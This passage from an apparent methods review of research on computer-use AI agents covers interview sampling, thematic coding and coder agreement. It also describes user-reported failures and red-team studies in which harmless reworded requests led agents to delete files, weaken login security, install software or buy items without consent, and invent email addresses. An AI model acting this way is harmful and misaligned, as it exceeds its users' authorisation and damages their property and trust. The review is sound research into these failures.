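A team can reduce this dependence by recording whether the participant or the interviewer raised each problem first, and by having someone who hasn't read the Reddit posts code the transcripts. Problems that participants raised on their own and that also appear in the posts are then much better supported.

### What fourteen people can miss

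Suppose the 14 interviewees were a random sample of all users of such agents. If a share *p* of users has encountered a certain problem, the chance that a random user has not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the 14 has is (1 − *p*)^14. This is about 4% (0.8^14) for a problem that 20% of users have encountered, and about 49% (0.95^14) for one that 5% have encountered.

| Share of users who have met the problem | Chance that 14 interviews miss it | Interviews needed for a 95% chance of including someone who has met it |
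|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 14 |
| 10% | 23% | 29 |
| 5% | 49% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |

Fourteen interviews are therefore enough to find the common problems, but there is about an even chance of missing one that affects one user in twenty. Missing rare problems matters because some, such as an unwanted purchase, are expensive.

By the same formula, a problem that none of 14 randomly chosen users has met could still affect up to about 19% of all users, at the conventional 95% confidence limit. If three of the 14 have met it, the share among all users could be between about 5% and 51%. A report can say "three of 14 participants" but should not convert this to "21% of users". Zhang and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure how common problems are.

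Real volunteers reveal fewer problems than these figures suggest, because the formula assumes that everyone who has met a problem noticed it, remembers it and mentions it. If only half of them do, the chance of missing a problem met by 20% of users rises from 4% to 23%, the same as for a problem met by 10%. The formula also assumes that participants are drawn independently from all users, but six of these 14 had used agents from the same GLM family and nearly all were comfortable with technology. Even a very large sample of engineers may miss a problem that only affects people who don't know that an agent's permissions can be limited. Enthusiasts run more tasks and so meet some problems more often than other people, which helps in compiling a list of problems but makes the counts even less representative.

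### When to stop

Many qualitative researchers continue interviewing until saturation, the point at which new interviews add no themes, rather than fixing the number of interviews in advance. In *Demystification and Actualisation of Data Saturation in Qualitative Research Through Thematic Analysis*, Naeem, Ozuem and colleagues defend saturation as a way to ensure that findings are robust and that researchers have made full use of their data. Researchers who use saturation also don't have to guess beforehand how common a problem is.

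However, researchers can easily declare saturation too early. Three interviews in a row with nothing new may not be enough, because a problem met by 10% of users will be absent from three random interviews 73% of the time. Interviews also reach saturation sooner when the participants resemble each other. New types of problem can keep appearing well after the first sample. In the Reddit part of their study, Mittal and colleagues read a first set of 120 posts about failures by hand and identified 17 types. They then had a language model search progressively larger samples, running into the thousands of posts, and found six more types before a round added nothing.

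Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, noted that existing guidelines ranged from about 2 participants to over 400, and proposed calculating the number instead. Their calculation resembles the one above but can require a theme to come up more than once, which is wise when a single story may turn out to be secondhand. By their calculation, interviewers need 29 participants to have an 80% chance of hearing at least twice about something that 10% of people have experienced. With 14 participants, the chance is about 42%.

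The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose approach to thematic analysis Zhang and colleagues drew on, reject both answers. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, they dispute attempts to say how many interviews produce saturation. In their approach, researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than waiting for themes to "emerge" from the data, and can always find something more in the same transcripts. In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems* (2016), Braun and Clarke object that the calculation brings a quantitative logic into exploratory work, and fear that funders and reviewers will use it to judge studies. Fugard and Potts had already said they did not mean the calculation as a ritual requirement.

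For research on agents, the calculation seems more useful than its critics suggest. A report such as "The agent bought something I hadn't asked for" describes an event that either happened to a participant or didn't, so it makes sense to estimate how many interviews are needed to hear of one. The critics' case is stronger for themes such as feeling responsible for an agent's mistakes, where much depends on how the researcher interprets the transcript. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why they chose 14 participants. It would have helped to know whether the last few interviews were still turning up new kinds of incident.

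## Sorting accounts into categories

Researchers usually turn posts and transcripts into findings through thematic analysis, in which they label passages of text and group the labels into themes.

### From passages to themes

An invented post might read: "I asked it to reorder one pack of printer paper. It said done, so I shut the laptop. Two packs came. It never asked me. Now I open the basket myself every time."

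A researcher first reads the whole collection without labelling anything, to get a sense of its contents. On the next reading, the researcher gives each relevant passage a short label, called a code.

| Passage | Code |
|---|---|
| "Asked it to reorder printer paper, one pack" | Stated the quantity |
| "It said done, so I shut the laptop" | Relied on the agent's report |
| "Two packs came" | Wrong quantity; found out on delivery |
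| "It never asked me" | Recalls no confirmation request |
| "Now I open the basket myself every time" | Checks every purchase |

Even codes this plain involve some interpretation. "It never asked me" could mean that the agent placed the order without asking for confirmation, or that it asked "Place the order?" without mentioning the quantity. The word "recalls" in the code allows for either meaning.

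The researcher then compares codes across the collection. Suppose another user discovered a wrong hotel date at the reception desk, and a third heard from a colleague that an email had gone to the wrong person. Together with "found out on delivery", these accounts suggest a theme such as "Users learn of mistakes from the outside world". "Shopping" would be a poor theme for the same posts because it only names a topic.

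Next the researcher rereads the passages under each theme and looks for cases that don't fit, such as users who caught the mistake on the screen. If there are many, the researcher narrows or splits the theme. Finally the researcher names the theme, defines it in a sentence or two, and chooses quotations.

Ma and colleagues show these steps on real posts in their study of the OpenClaw agent. One researcher gave separate labels to posts about runs that ended without any action, a back-up model that answered without an error message, and finished-looking work that nobody had tested. The researcher grouped these as "silent or partial failure", then combined them with posts by users who had gone back to checking the work themselves to form the theme "finishing a run stopped meaning the work was done".

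The researcher made 63 codes, 24 sub-themes and 12 themes. Each of the study's six groups of values has exactly two themes, and each theme has two sub-themes. People's accounts are unlikely to divide that evenly, so the researcher probably adjusted the themes somewhat to fit this pattern.

### Four stages, and one order that fits them all

Zhang and colleagues analysed the posts and interviews together and sorted the failures into 15 types under four stages of an agent's work. The double order of printer paper could belong to any of the four stages.

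| Stage | Types of failure | How the double order could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Complex setup, poor division of the task into steps, misread instructions, gaps in knowledge | The agent misread the quantity |
| Action | Faulty clicks, trouble with changing or unusual pages, misidentified buttons, outside checks such as CAPTCHAs, unsupported platforms | It clicked "Add to basket" twice |
| Output | Inaccurate results, unsatisfactory results | It reported the order as correct |
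| Feedback | Poor recovery from errors, settings and instructions that are hard to adjust, slowness, high cost | The basket showed two packs and it carried on |

More than one of these may apply to the same order. The person who posted knows only that two packs arrived, so a coder who picks a stage is usually guessing at the cause.

The preprint classifies over-ordering in two ways. It puts a poster's report of an agent that ordered two items without notice in the action category, as a faulty click. It puts ordering too much because the user gave no quantity in the feedback category, as a problem with adjusting instructions. The distinction is sensible, but a coder can apply it only if the writer mentions what the user requested.

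Other failures are scattered across categories in the same way. An agent that missed small buttons is listed under action, one that selected the wrong flight dates under output, and one that selected the wrong spreadsheet columns under feedback. An agent that announced a click at (637, 20) but clicked at (1274, 40) is also under output. Both coordinates are exactly doubled, so the likely cause is a mismatch between screenshot and screen size, which is a clicking fault. Two interviewees describe agents that kept entering and leaving a menu, but one loop is listed under input and the other under feedback.

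Overlap between stages does little harm in a catalogue, and Zhang and colleagues give no totals by stage. It becomes a problem when someone counts incidents by stage. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 40 fit only action, 30 fit only feedback, and 30 fit both. If the team assigns each incident to one stage, action's share can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on a rule for overlapping cases that readers may never see. If the team counts an incident under both stages, the shares are 70% and 60%, which is fine as long as they are not added together or shown in a pie chart.

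For the consequences of failures, the preprint uses three levels of influence:

- effects on the user and the task, such as lost money, frustration, extra work and abandoned tasks
- threats to security and privacy
- effects on trust, adoption and society

The double order belongs at the lowest level because it cost money, and arguably also at the highest because the writer no longer trusts the agent with a shopping basket. High cost also appears twice in the scheme, as a type of failure and as an influence.

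Zhang and colleagues then match each type of failure with remedies. System-side remedies change the agent or its environment, and user-side remedies are actions people take, such as writing fuller instructions or watching the agent. Of the 15 types, eight have only system-side remedies, five have only user-side ones, and two have both. Human oversight is listed as a remedy for only two types, faulty clicks and inaccurate results. It isn't listed for poor recovery from errors, although the preprint elsewhere describes a user who told an agent where it should have searched. The matching is best read as a summary of their suggestions, since it doesn't measure what users do.

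A team that wants to count incidents should record several facts about each one instead of choosing a single stage. For the printer paper incident, the team would record what the user asked for, what the agent did, whether it asked first, how the user found out, what it cost, and who fixed it. Most posts include at least some of these facts, and the team can mark the rest "not stated". It can also record the stage, but only when the writer or a log gives evidence of the cause.

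### What happened, what people heard and what they fear

Suppose the post about printer paper continued: "My brother's ordered five. One day it'll order a car." The post would then contain a firsthand experience, a secondhand report, and a fear. A coder who labels only the topic would record three unwanted purchases, although the writer experienced only one.

Zhang and colleagues kept worries in their sample and sorted them under the same headings as events. One user reported an event in which an agent ordered two items. The preprint describes an agent's claimed escape from Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, as "reportedly observed", so the reader can't tell whether the poster saw it or read about it. "Billions of hacker agent AI roaming the internet" is a fear about the future. The claimed escape and the fear both appear in the discussion of malicious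 exploitation, alongside reports of agents that tried to install software without permission.

The passage on financial losses shows why this matters. In its two quotations, one poster wonders whether agents will use so much bandwidth that the internet becomes unusable, and another claims that language models can't handle financial data at scale without committing fraud. Neither describes an actual loss. The preprint does include actual losses, such as a user who paid almost $3 for a request for a cat picture, but they are under the feedback stage. Someone who read only the passage on financial losses would find no evidence of actual losses and might not notice that it was missing.

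Coders can usually tell experiences, hearsay and fears apart by how they are written. Experiences tend to be told in the past tense, with "I" and a particular task. Hearsay includes a link, a mention of another person, or a word like "apparently". Fears include "could", "might" or "what if". Some sentences, such as "these things delete files", could be any of the three and need an "unclear" code. Coders need to code each passage separately because a single post can contain all three.

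The OpenClaw study does somewhat better here because its screening removed second-hand posts. However, the screening tested whether the writer had used the agent, and users can still worry about harms they haven't experienced. For example, one poster who had run OpenClaw for months was "increasingly worried about prompt injection", meaning hidden instructions in a web page or message that redirect an agent.

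Ma and colleagues count such worries together with real damage. Their outcome "risk exposure" covers harm that the writer experienced, observed or clearly anticipated. The coding instructions exclude a bare concern, but one of the study's own examples is a piece of advice, "Just don't give it access to anything important". The label "not met", for values that the agent failed to respect, also includes values that were only threatened.

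Ma and colleagues report 1,026 posts about risk exposure, and the value at stake was met in only 10.7% of them. The other 89.3% don't necessarily describe harm that had occurred, because anticipated harm has its own category only in the close reading of 240 excerpts, as the sub-theme "Anticipated rather than experienced harm". They conclude from that reading that people who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted, not damage they had suffered. Another field in the coding instructions, with the options "happened", "heard" and "feared", would have shown how many posts this was true of.

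### Measuring whether coders agree

If two people sort the same posts, a team can measure how often they agree. For example, both could read the same 100 posts and record whether each writer reports that the agent bought something without being asked.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

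The two coders agree on 20 + 65 = 85 of the 100 posts, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Coder A says yes to 25% of posts and coder B to 30%, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% and both say no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.60.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

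kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Whether 0.625 is good enough depends on the standard used. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) quotes a much-cited 1977 scale on which anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", though the scale's creators admitted that its divisions were "clearly arbitrary". It also quotes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who customarily requires 0.800 and accepts nothing below 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. His limits apply to a related measure, alpha, which is about 0.63 for these 100 posts and so falls below even the lower limit.

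The estimate is also rough. With only 100 posts, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about 0.45 to 0.80.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a category is rare, as serious harms usually are. If both coders say yes to 2 posts, both say no to 90, and each alone says yes to another 4, they agree on 92% of posts, more than before. But chance agreement is now about 0.89, and kappa falls to 0.29. Kappa is low because the coders found ten possible cases between them and agreed on only two. Reporting only the 92% would hide this disagreement.

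The 15 disputed posts in the table are probably more useful than the agreement figure. If coder B accepted ten posts that coder A rejected, and most of those posts express fear of a purchase, the coding instructions should say how to code fears.

### Whether agreement belongs in interpretive work

Researchers who use thematic analysis disagree about whether to calculate such figures. *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis* divides the method into coding reliability, codebook and reflexive schools. In the coding reliability school, several people independently apply a structured codebook and then measure their agreement, usually with kappa, according to the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*. The reflexive school follows Braun and Clarke's interpretive approach, described earlier.

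The case for measuring agreement is strongest when a study reports numbers. If two people with the same instructions sort the same posts differently, a statement such as "30% of posts describe unwanted purchases" partly reflects who did the sorting. Readers can't redo the sorting, so they need some sign that another coder would have reached a similar figure. McDonald and colleagues add that measuring agreement can expose vague definitions and overlapping categories. Zhang and colleagues have two places for over-ordering, an overlap that a second coder would soon have noticed.

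Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, object that editors, reviewers and authors treat reliability measures as a requirement for all thematic analysis, even though its versions differ in philosophy as well as procedure. One reason to take the objection seriously is that two coders with the same training can share the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a reading is right. Coders also agree most easily on shallow codes, such as whether the printer-paper post mentions a basket. Whether "Now I open the basket myself every time" expresses resignation or a new sense of competence is a harder and more interesting question, but a team that needs a high kappa has a reason to drop it.

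McDonald and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a rigid demand for reliability can make researchers less sensitive to nuance and push aside minority perspectives. They advise against agreement figures when developing the codes is part of the analysis, when a single researcher does the work, or when the coding needs hardly any interpretation. They recommend considering them when several coders must be consistent, when a team applies an existing codebook, or when it reports quantities. Only about one in nine of the qualitative papers they sampled from the field's two main conferences, from 2016 to 2018, gave such a figure.

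Their advice seems right for research on agents, because it ties the agreement figure to the claim being made. Zhang and colleagues say they drew on Braun and Clarke's reflexive method and, consistent with that, report neither an agreement figure nor any count by category. But their 15 types look like a ready-made codebook, and other teams will be tempted to use them as one. A team that uses them to calculate percentages needs to define the types, settle the overlaps and test whether two people apply them consistently. Ma and colleagues did both kinds of work in one study, publishing agreement figures for the labels they counted but not for the themes, which didn't affect any count.

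### Language models as coders

Ma and colleagues labelled their 73,093 posts with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each post, the model picked one of 21 values and one of 18 parts of the agent, judged whether the value was met, and, where the text allowed, picked one of nine outcomes. Six people working in three pairs then checked the labels on 400 posts.

| Label | Kappa between coders | Model's accuracy | Model's macro-F1 |
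|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (first-person or not) | 0.906 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Part of the agent | 0.797 | 0.900 | 0.863 |
| Value | 0.897 | 0.943 | 0.635 |
| Met or not met | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.747 |
| Outcome | 0.918 | 0.961 | 0.604 |

Accuracy is the share of the coders' decisions that matched the model's label. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each category, then averages those scores, so a category with five posts counts as much as one with a hundred.

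These kappas are high, but the coders saw the model's label before deciding, and the label stood if they left the cell blank. Two coders who skimmed would therefore agree with the model and with each other. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* explains that an agreement figure is meaningful only if the coders work separately, before any discussion. Ma and colleagues' coders did enter their decisions before discussing them, but they all started from the same suggested answers. The team had also used these 400 posts to develop the codebook. The kappas are therefore better read as an upper limit on how well independent coders would agree than as an estimate of it. Ma and colleagues disclose all this and describe the procedure as assisted, not blind.

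Some of the low macro-F1 scores look worse than they are because the calculation treated any variant wording that a coder typed as a separate category. For "met or not met", the published score is 0.747. Three labels (met, not met and blank) scoring near 0.995 and one stray label scoring zero would average about 0.746. Similar stray labels may have lowered the scores for values and outcomes, but nobody can tell by how much without the category-level results.

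The rare categories remain a concern because they include the ones that matter most for oversight. Only 1,914 posts in the full dataset have the outcome "supervision workload", the effort of watching and checking the agent. If the checked sample had the same mix, it contained about nine such posts and about five on risk exposure, far too few to show how well the model recognizes either outcome. An error rate of 4% across 73,093 posts also means about 2,850 wrong outcome labels, which is more than the total number of posts on supervision workload. Ma and colleagues also advise caution about rare categories.

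Classification errors can badly distort estimates of how common a rare category is. Suppose a model finds 80% of the posts that really describe an unwanted purchase and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If it flags 5% of all posts, the true share *p* satisfies 0.05 = 0.80*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*), which gives about 2.6%. The flagged share is nearly double the true share, and more than half the flagged posts are false alarms, even though the model labels about 97% of posts correctly.

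The team can correct the count by measuring these two error rates on posts that weren't used to write the instructions. It should randomly sample enough posts that the model flagged and enough that it didn't, and hide the model's labels from the coders. At a minute a post, two people can each check 400 posts for one category in about seven hours.

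## Unexpected actions and frustration that users report

I4, a participant interviewed by Zhang and colleagues, asked an agent about the weather, and the agent began operating the computer. I4 wondered whether it was about to change the system language. As in many such accounts, the user saw the screen but not what led to the action, so any explanation has to come from how agents work. A chatbot answers a question with text, whereas a GUI agent mostly outputs clicks and keystrokes, so it may treat even a question as a task to do on the computer.

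### Why agents do things nobody asked for

Agents sometimes misinterpret a single word. I3 asked for a spreadsheet but received a survey. This mistake is easier to understand if the request was in Chinese, because *biaoge* can mean either a table or a form to fill in. Another agent interpreted the brand name Yidiandian literally, as "a little bit". Both agents went ahead with one meaning without asking.

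In other cases the agent aims at the right thing but clicks something else. If the program shrinks the screenshot before sending it to the model, it has to scale the model's coordinates back up. P155's agent, which clicked at exactly double the coordinates it had announced, may have gone wrong at this step. Doubling would be correct if the screenshot had been shrunk to half size, but if it was sent at full size, the click would land twice as far from the top left corner as the button. It is unclear from the quotation whether the click missed, so the agent may have clicked the right place and only displayed the wrong coordinates.

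The wrong flight dates need a different explanation. In thread P3, a user asked for the 19th and the 26th, but the agent selected the 18th and the 27th, moving the first date back a day and the second forward a day. A scaling or time-zone error should move both dates in the same direction, since dates a week apart in the same month sit one above the other in a calendar. The agent may have clicked one square off both times, or it may have widened the trip on purpose because it took the 19th and 26th as days when the traveller had to be at the destination. A log of the agent's text before each click could show which happened.

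Timing also causes missed clicks. I8 described buttons that appear for only a few seconds, while the agent needed about five seconds for each call to the model. By the time the agent clicks, its screenshot is out of date. The click may land on whatever has replaced the button, which would look to the user like an unexplained action.

Some unexpected actions come from gaps in the request. Many web forms can't be submitted until every required field has a value, so an agent without a quantity or an address must either ask the user or make up a value. The preprint mentions the word "example" in an address field, and orders that were too large because the request gave no quantity, but it doesn't attribute either to a particular user. More detailed instructions help only up to a point. I12 pointed out that someone ordering milk tea can't know all the options, or what the shop calls them, before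 seeing the menu.

Two posters, P73 and P183, reported agents that tried to install software without consent. A plausible cause is that a program was missing and installing it was the obvious next step. The users had approved the goal and hadn't specified that installation needed separate approval. An agent could try to make a purchase without consent for the same reason.

The user in thread P3 also asked for people's contact details and received LinkedIn information and email addresses that were "entirely made up". Company email addresses usually follow a pattern, so a language model can generate a convincing one without having seen it. A user who watches the whole run may still miss this kind of error, because nothing unusual happens on the screen.

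Some agents got stuck in loops. I13's agent kept clicking into something and backing out again, and P65's kept generating clicks with empty coordinates. The preprint connects such loops to agents' limited memory of their own actions. If the model receives only the instruction and the current screen, it gets the same input each time it returns to a screen, so it will usually take the same action again.

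P6's agent also repeated itself, producing an error and a new message every day, even after the user told it to stop. Perhaps this was a scheduled task, and the user's instruction in the conversation didn't cancel the schedule.

### Slow, expensive and in the way

Setting up an agent frustrated some users. I4 had to create a Windows virtual machine, a simulated second computer, just to run one. I6 found that installing an agent took a long time and that using it afterwards was still a nuisance.

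Users quantified slowness more often than any other complaint. P10 and P81 estimated that agents were two to three times slower than doing the job by hand, and I3 estimated five to ten times. P50 reported a task that took over two hours with the agent and would have taken "3 minutes if I did it", or about 40 times as long. Nobody timed both methods. Slow steps alone can't explain P50's case, because two hours at five seconds a step is 1,440 steps, far more than a three-minute job needs. The agent probably spent most of the time stuck in a loop or waiting for an answer to a question.

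The cost complaints mostly concern tokens, the units of text and image data by which developers charge for a model. P208 reported that Claude's computer use consumed ten times as many tokens because it included all the old screenshots. This is plausible, because if every step resends all the earlier screenshots, a run of *n* steps sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2 screenshots instead of *n*, which is ten times as many at 19 steps. If a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, ten steps would send 55 screenshots, or 82,500 tokens, close to the 75,000 that P142 reported for about a minute of use.

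A developer can cut this cost by dropping old screenshots, but then the agent loses its record of what it has tried and is more likely to loop. Loops also cost money, as when I14's agent used up tokens retrying a step it could not get past.

Other delays come from the agent's questions and the website's checks. When an agent asked for confirmation at every step, some users felt they might as well do the task themselves. I7 had to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software, for each ticket booking. I14's agent could not publish to a WeChat account because the login required a QR code. P1 never got as far as verification because it "seemed like it would be too much trouble", and success rates don't count users who are put off in this way.

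Finally, some agents take over the screen, so the user can't do much else while they work, which affects whether the agent saves any time. I2 said that this wore out a user's patience even when the agent worked efficiently. On a phone, I2's agent spent so long looking for apps inside folders that I2 worried the phone would lock before the agent finished.

### When a finished task leaves the user worse off

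Suppose booking a hotel takes 10 minutes by hand and 25 minutes with an agent, which is in line with the milder complaints about speed. Suppose also that one in four of the agent's bookings goes wrong and takes the user 12 minutes to fix.

| Minutes of the user's time | Watching the agent | Doing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting | 25 | 0 |
| Answering questions and returning to other work | 0 | 3 |
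| Checking the result | 1 | 2 |
| Total for a successful booking | 27 | 6 |
| Repairs, averaged over all bookings | 3 | 3 |
| Average total | 30 | 9 |

The user who watches the agent spends 27 minutes on a ten-minute job, but might still call it a success if an interviewer asked only whether the agent had made the booking. The user who does something else while the agent works saves four minutes on a successful booking, but only one minute on average once repairs are included. If one booking in three went wrong, this user would save no time on average.

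The numbers are invented, but some conclusions hold for a wide range of values. The agent's speed matters less than whether the user can leave. An agent that occupies the screen or asks a question every two minutes puts the user in the first column. Skipping the check saves two minutes, but the user may then discover a wrong date at the reception desk, where fixing it takes much longer than twelve minutes. The comparison also depends on the user. Someone who finds using a mouse painful may need 40 minutes for the same booking, which makes even the slow agent well worth using.

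The table does not cover money or users' moods. The user with the $3 cat picture also complained that agents sometimes refused tasks without a clear reason. People remember these refusals even though they lose little time to them.

### What people fear

Most of the security and privacy concerns that Zhang and colleagues report were about things that had not happened to the people who raised them. One interviewee asked whether an agent that has logged in once stays logged in. P9 was unsure whether an agent would use a saved password to pay. P140 wondered whether a company might sell users' data as a product. Others worried about prompt injection, software that copies itself, and agents turning home computers into a network for criminals.

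P180 observed that agents take a screenshot after every move or click, as many do, and feared what might happen to the screenshots afterwards.

This part of the preprint reports few events. They include the attempted installations and P60's complaint that an agent "opens itself back up when you aren't paying attention". This is limited evidence of harm, but users' posts are a poor source of evidence for harms that users can't see.

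According to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when the user has switched off access to browsing history and never opened the assistant. The allegation is unproven, but a specialist could test it by recording what the browser sends. If it is true, many users lost privacy in the way they feared but saw nothing to report.

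I12 thought that even a "few tenths of a percent" risk would hold back adoption, because it would be hard to say who was liable.

### Harm from ordinary requests in controlled tests

To find out whether an agent might delete someone's files, two research teams ran agents on test computers where nothing valuable could be lost, gave them requests that contained no attack, and recorded what the agents did. More user posts won't settle the question, because most people whose agents came close to deleting their files never knew.

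Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built AutoElicit, a system that rewords harmless requests until an agent does something harmful. For each of 66 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, a language model proposed plausible harms and small changes of wording that might lead to them without asking for them. This produced 361 reworded requests. An agent carried out each one, and other models summarized the run and judged whether it had caused harm. If it hadn't, the system changed the wording again, for up to ten rounds. Three more models rejected wordings that sounded unrealistic or openly asked for the harm.

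In one example, the user wanted a remote-login account with limited rights. The agent switched on password login for the whole machine, which weakened the protection of every account on it. With GPT-5 doing the rewording, these are the shares of requests that led to harm:

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
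| Claude Opus 4.5 (sample of 120 requests) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These figures are probably too high, because three researchers confirmed only 79.5% of the runs they checked that the automatic judge had flagged. In a separate test of Opus 4.5 on the requests that had caused the worst harm with Haiku, the judge flagged harm for 93.3% of the operating-system requests. The researchers confirmed it for 56.7%, which is still high for requests that contain no attack.

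The table's results come from a system that searched for wordings that fail, so they don't show the chance that an agent harms its user on a given day. The check that the team ran first is a better guide to ordinary risk. They gave Haiku each task five times in its original wording and kept only the tasks that caused no harm. Haiku's results cover 58 of the 66 tasks, which implies that the other eight caused harm at least once. If every run carried the same risk, that risk would be about 2.5%. Ten runs at that risk would cause harm at least once about 23% of the time, so the new wordings must account for most of the effect and repetition for a smaller part.

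Jones and colleagues also tried 117 confirmed requests on seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, 35.0% to 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once. The weakness therefore isn't limited to the two Claude models on which the team had found these wordings.

The study covers only some of the problems users report. It excludes slips, such as clicking "Delete" when aiming for "Save", and actions that are merely irrelevant, so it doesn't address wrong columns or doubled coordinates. It does cover vague requests. In one pattern it found, the agent deleted too much after a loosely worded request to clean up. The posters probably pictured a more dramatic cause, but this finding makes their fear of losing files look reasonable.

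The second team, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, presented its results in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They studied what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They wrote 90 tasks by hand, in three groups of 30:

- The instruction is harmless but the context isn't, as when the user wants a text file posted as a comment and the file contains a threat.
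- The instruction leaves something out, so the agent has to guess or ask.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible.

The study tested nine models, with at most 15 steps per task. A language model judged whether the agent in each run intended the undesired action and whether it fully carried it out. On average, agents intended the action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. The judge agreed with human labels 93.75% of the time on 48 runs, all by one model.

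The second group of tasks comes closest to what users report. One task asks for the script that tidies up a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. Other agents made up email addresses or the amount of a money transfer, much like the invented contact details in thread P3. In this group, intention averaged 74.0% and completion averaged 42.6%.

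Much of the third group doesn't involve unrequested actions. An agent that disables the firewall "to enhance security" has done exactly what the user asked, though a good assistant would object to such a foolish request. One task in this group resembles the loops that users report. When asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, long before YouTube existed, agents scrolled endlessly.

Again, these percentages are not everyday rates, because the team tried the tasks out on various agents and refined them until they reliably produced the behavior. Readers of secondhand accounts can easily miss this. Danelski (2026), in *Blind Ambition*, a press release from the University of California, Riverside, mentions "targeted tests" but also reports that agents caused damage 41% of the time, and a hurried reader will probably remember only the percentage.

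Llama 3.2 11B, a small model, intended the undesired action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%, mostly because it wasn't capable enough. GPT-4.1 intended it about as often, in 84.4% of tasks, but completed it in 54.1%. Making an agent better at clicking, without other changes, therefore lets more mistakes go through. I9's agent understood an order but got stuck on a broken payment page, which was frustrating. If the agent had got the order wrong, getting stuck would have saved I9 money.

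Training for computer use seems to help somewhat. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, at 63.3%, and OpenAI's computer-use model had a rate of 73.3%, below all the general-purpose models. Instructions to consider the context or to reflect before acting lowered the rates further but left a substantial risk. The percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but people still leave things out of their requests, which is the situation that produced these results.

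### Complaints in late 2026

Several of the early complaints now apply to fewer products. ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't occupy the user's screen, and auto browse in Chrome doesn't require a virtual machine. Logins have also become easier. OpenAI at first limited the cloud browser to public websites but later extended it to sites that require the user to sign in. Users who choose automatic approval modes get fewer confirmation requests. Agents that perform several actions per call should also be faster, though timings from users would be better evidence of this than the design.

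Other complaints have changed form. The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026) collects a week of comments from Hacker News, a technology forum. In one, a developer who writes about AI tools calls ChatGPT Work very powerful but "extraordinarily confusing". The difficulty used to be installing the agent, and now it is working out what the product does. In another, a user looking for a second-hand MacBook Pro reports that ChatGPT ignored the stated requirements and recommended deals without linking to any. This resembles the invented results of 2025.

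The site exists to document AI's downsides, so it is unlikely to include people whose searches went well. But it links to each comment and includes some people who disagreed. A researcher should use such a page to find the original threads, then cite the comments from those threads with their dates and replies.

Website blocking is the complaint that has clearly grown worse. In 2025, P55 feared that large parts of the internet would become inaccessible to agents that couldn't pass CAPTCHAs. By October 2026, this was happening for other reasons too. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarizes a news report that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab, citing security, keep agents out of customer accounts. Delta stops them from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak.

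Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites also block agents after mistaking them for scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. To the user, these blocks look the same as deliberate ones. One of the Hacker News commenters tried to cancel a phone subscription through ChatGPT's browser and reported that Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, had stopped it. The commenter didn't say whether the phone company wanted to keep agents out or had just left a default setting on.

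Takeover, the usual remedy for a CAPTCHA, doesn't always work against these blocks. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Agent not passing Cloudflare verification for chatgpt.com*, a user took control of the agent's browser on OpenAI's own site and ticked the box to confirm being human, but the check came back, and ticking the box again didn't help. Another user describes the same problem in *Cloud Flare block ChatGPT agent mode sandbox IP address*, after clicking the box "a million times". This is probably because the check also depends on the browser and network address, which belong to the agent's remote computer even when a person controls it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the underlying problem that websites can detect the intermediary but not the user behind it.

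In response, OpenAI signs the agent's requests so that websites can verify that they came from ChatGPT and let them through, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. This should reduce accidental blocks if the site's operator sets up the verification. It won't help with deliberate blocks, and a reliable signature also makes agents easier to block. Records of these complaints are more useful if they include the website, the date and the exact message, because a site that blocks an agent may let it in a few months later.

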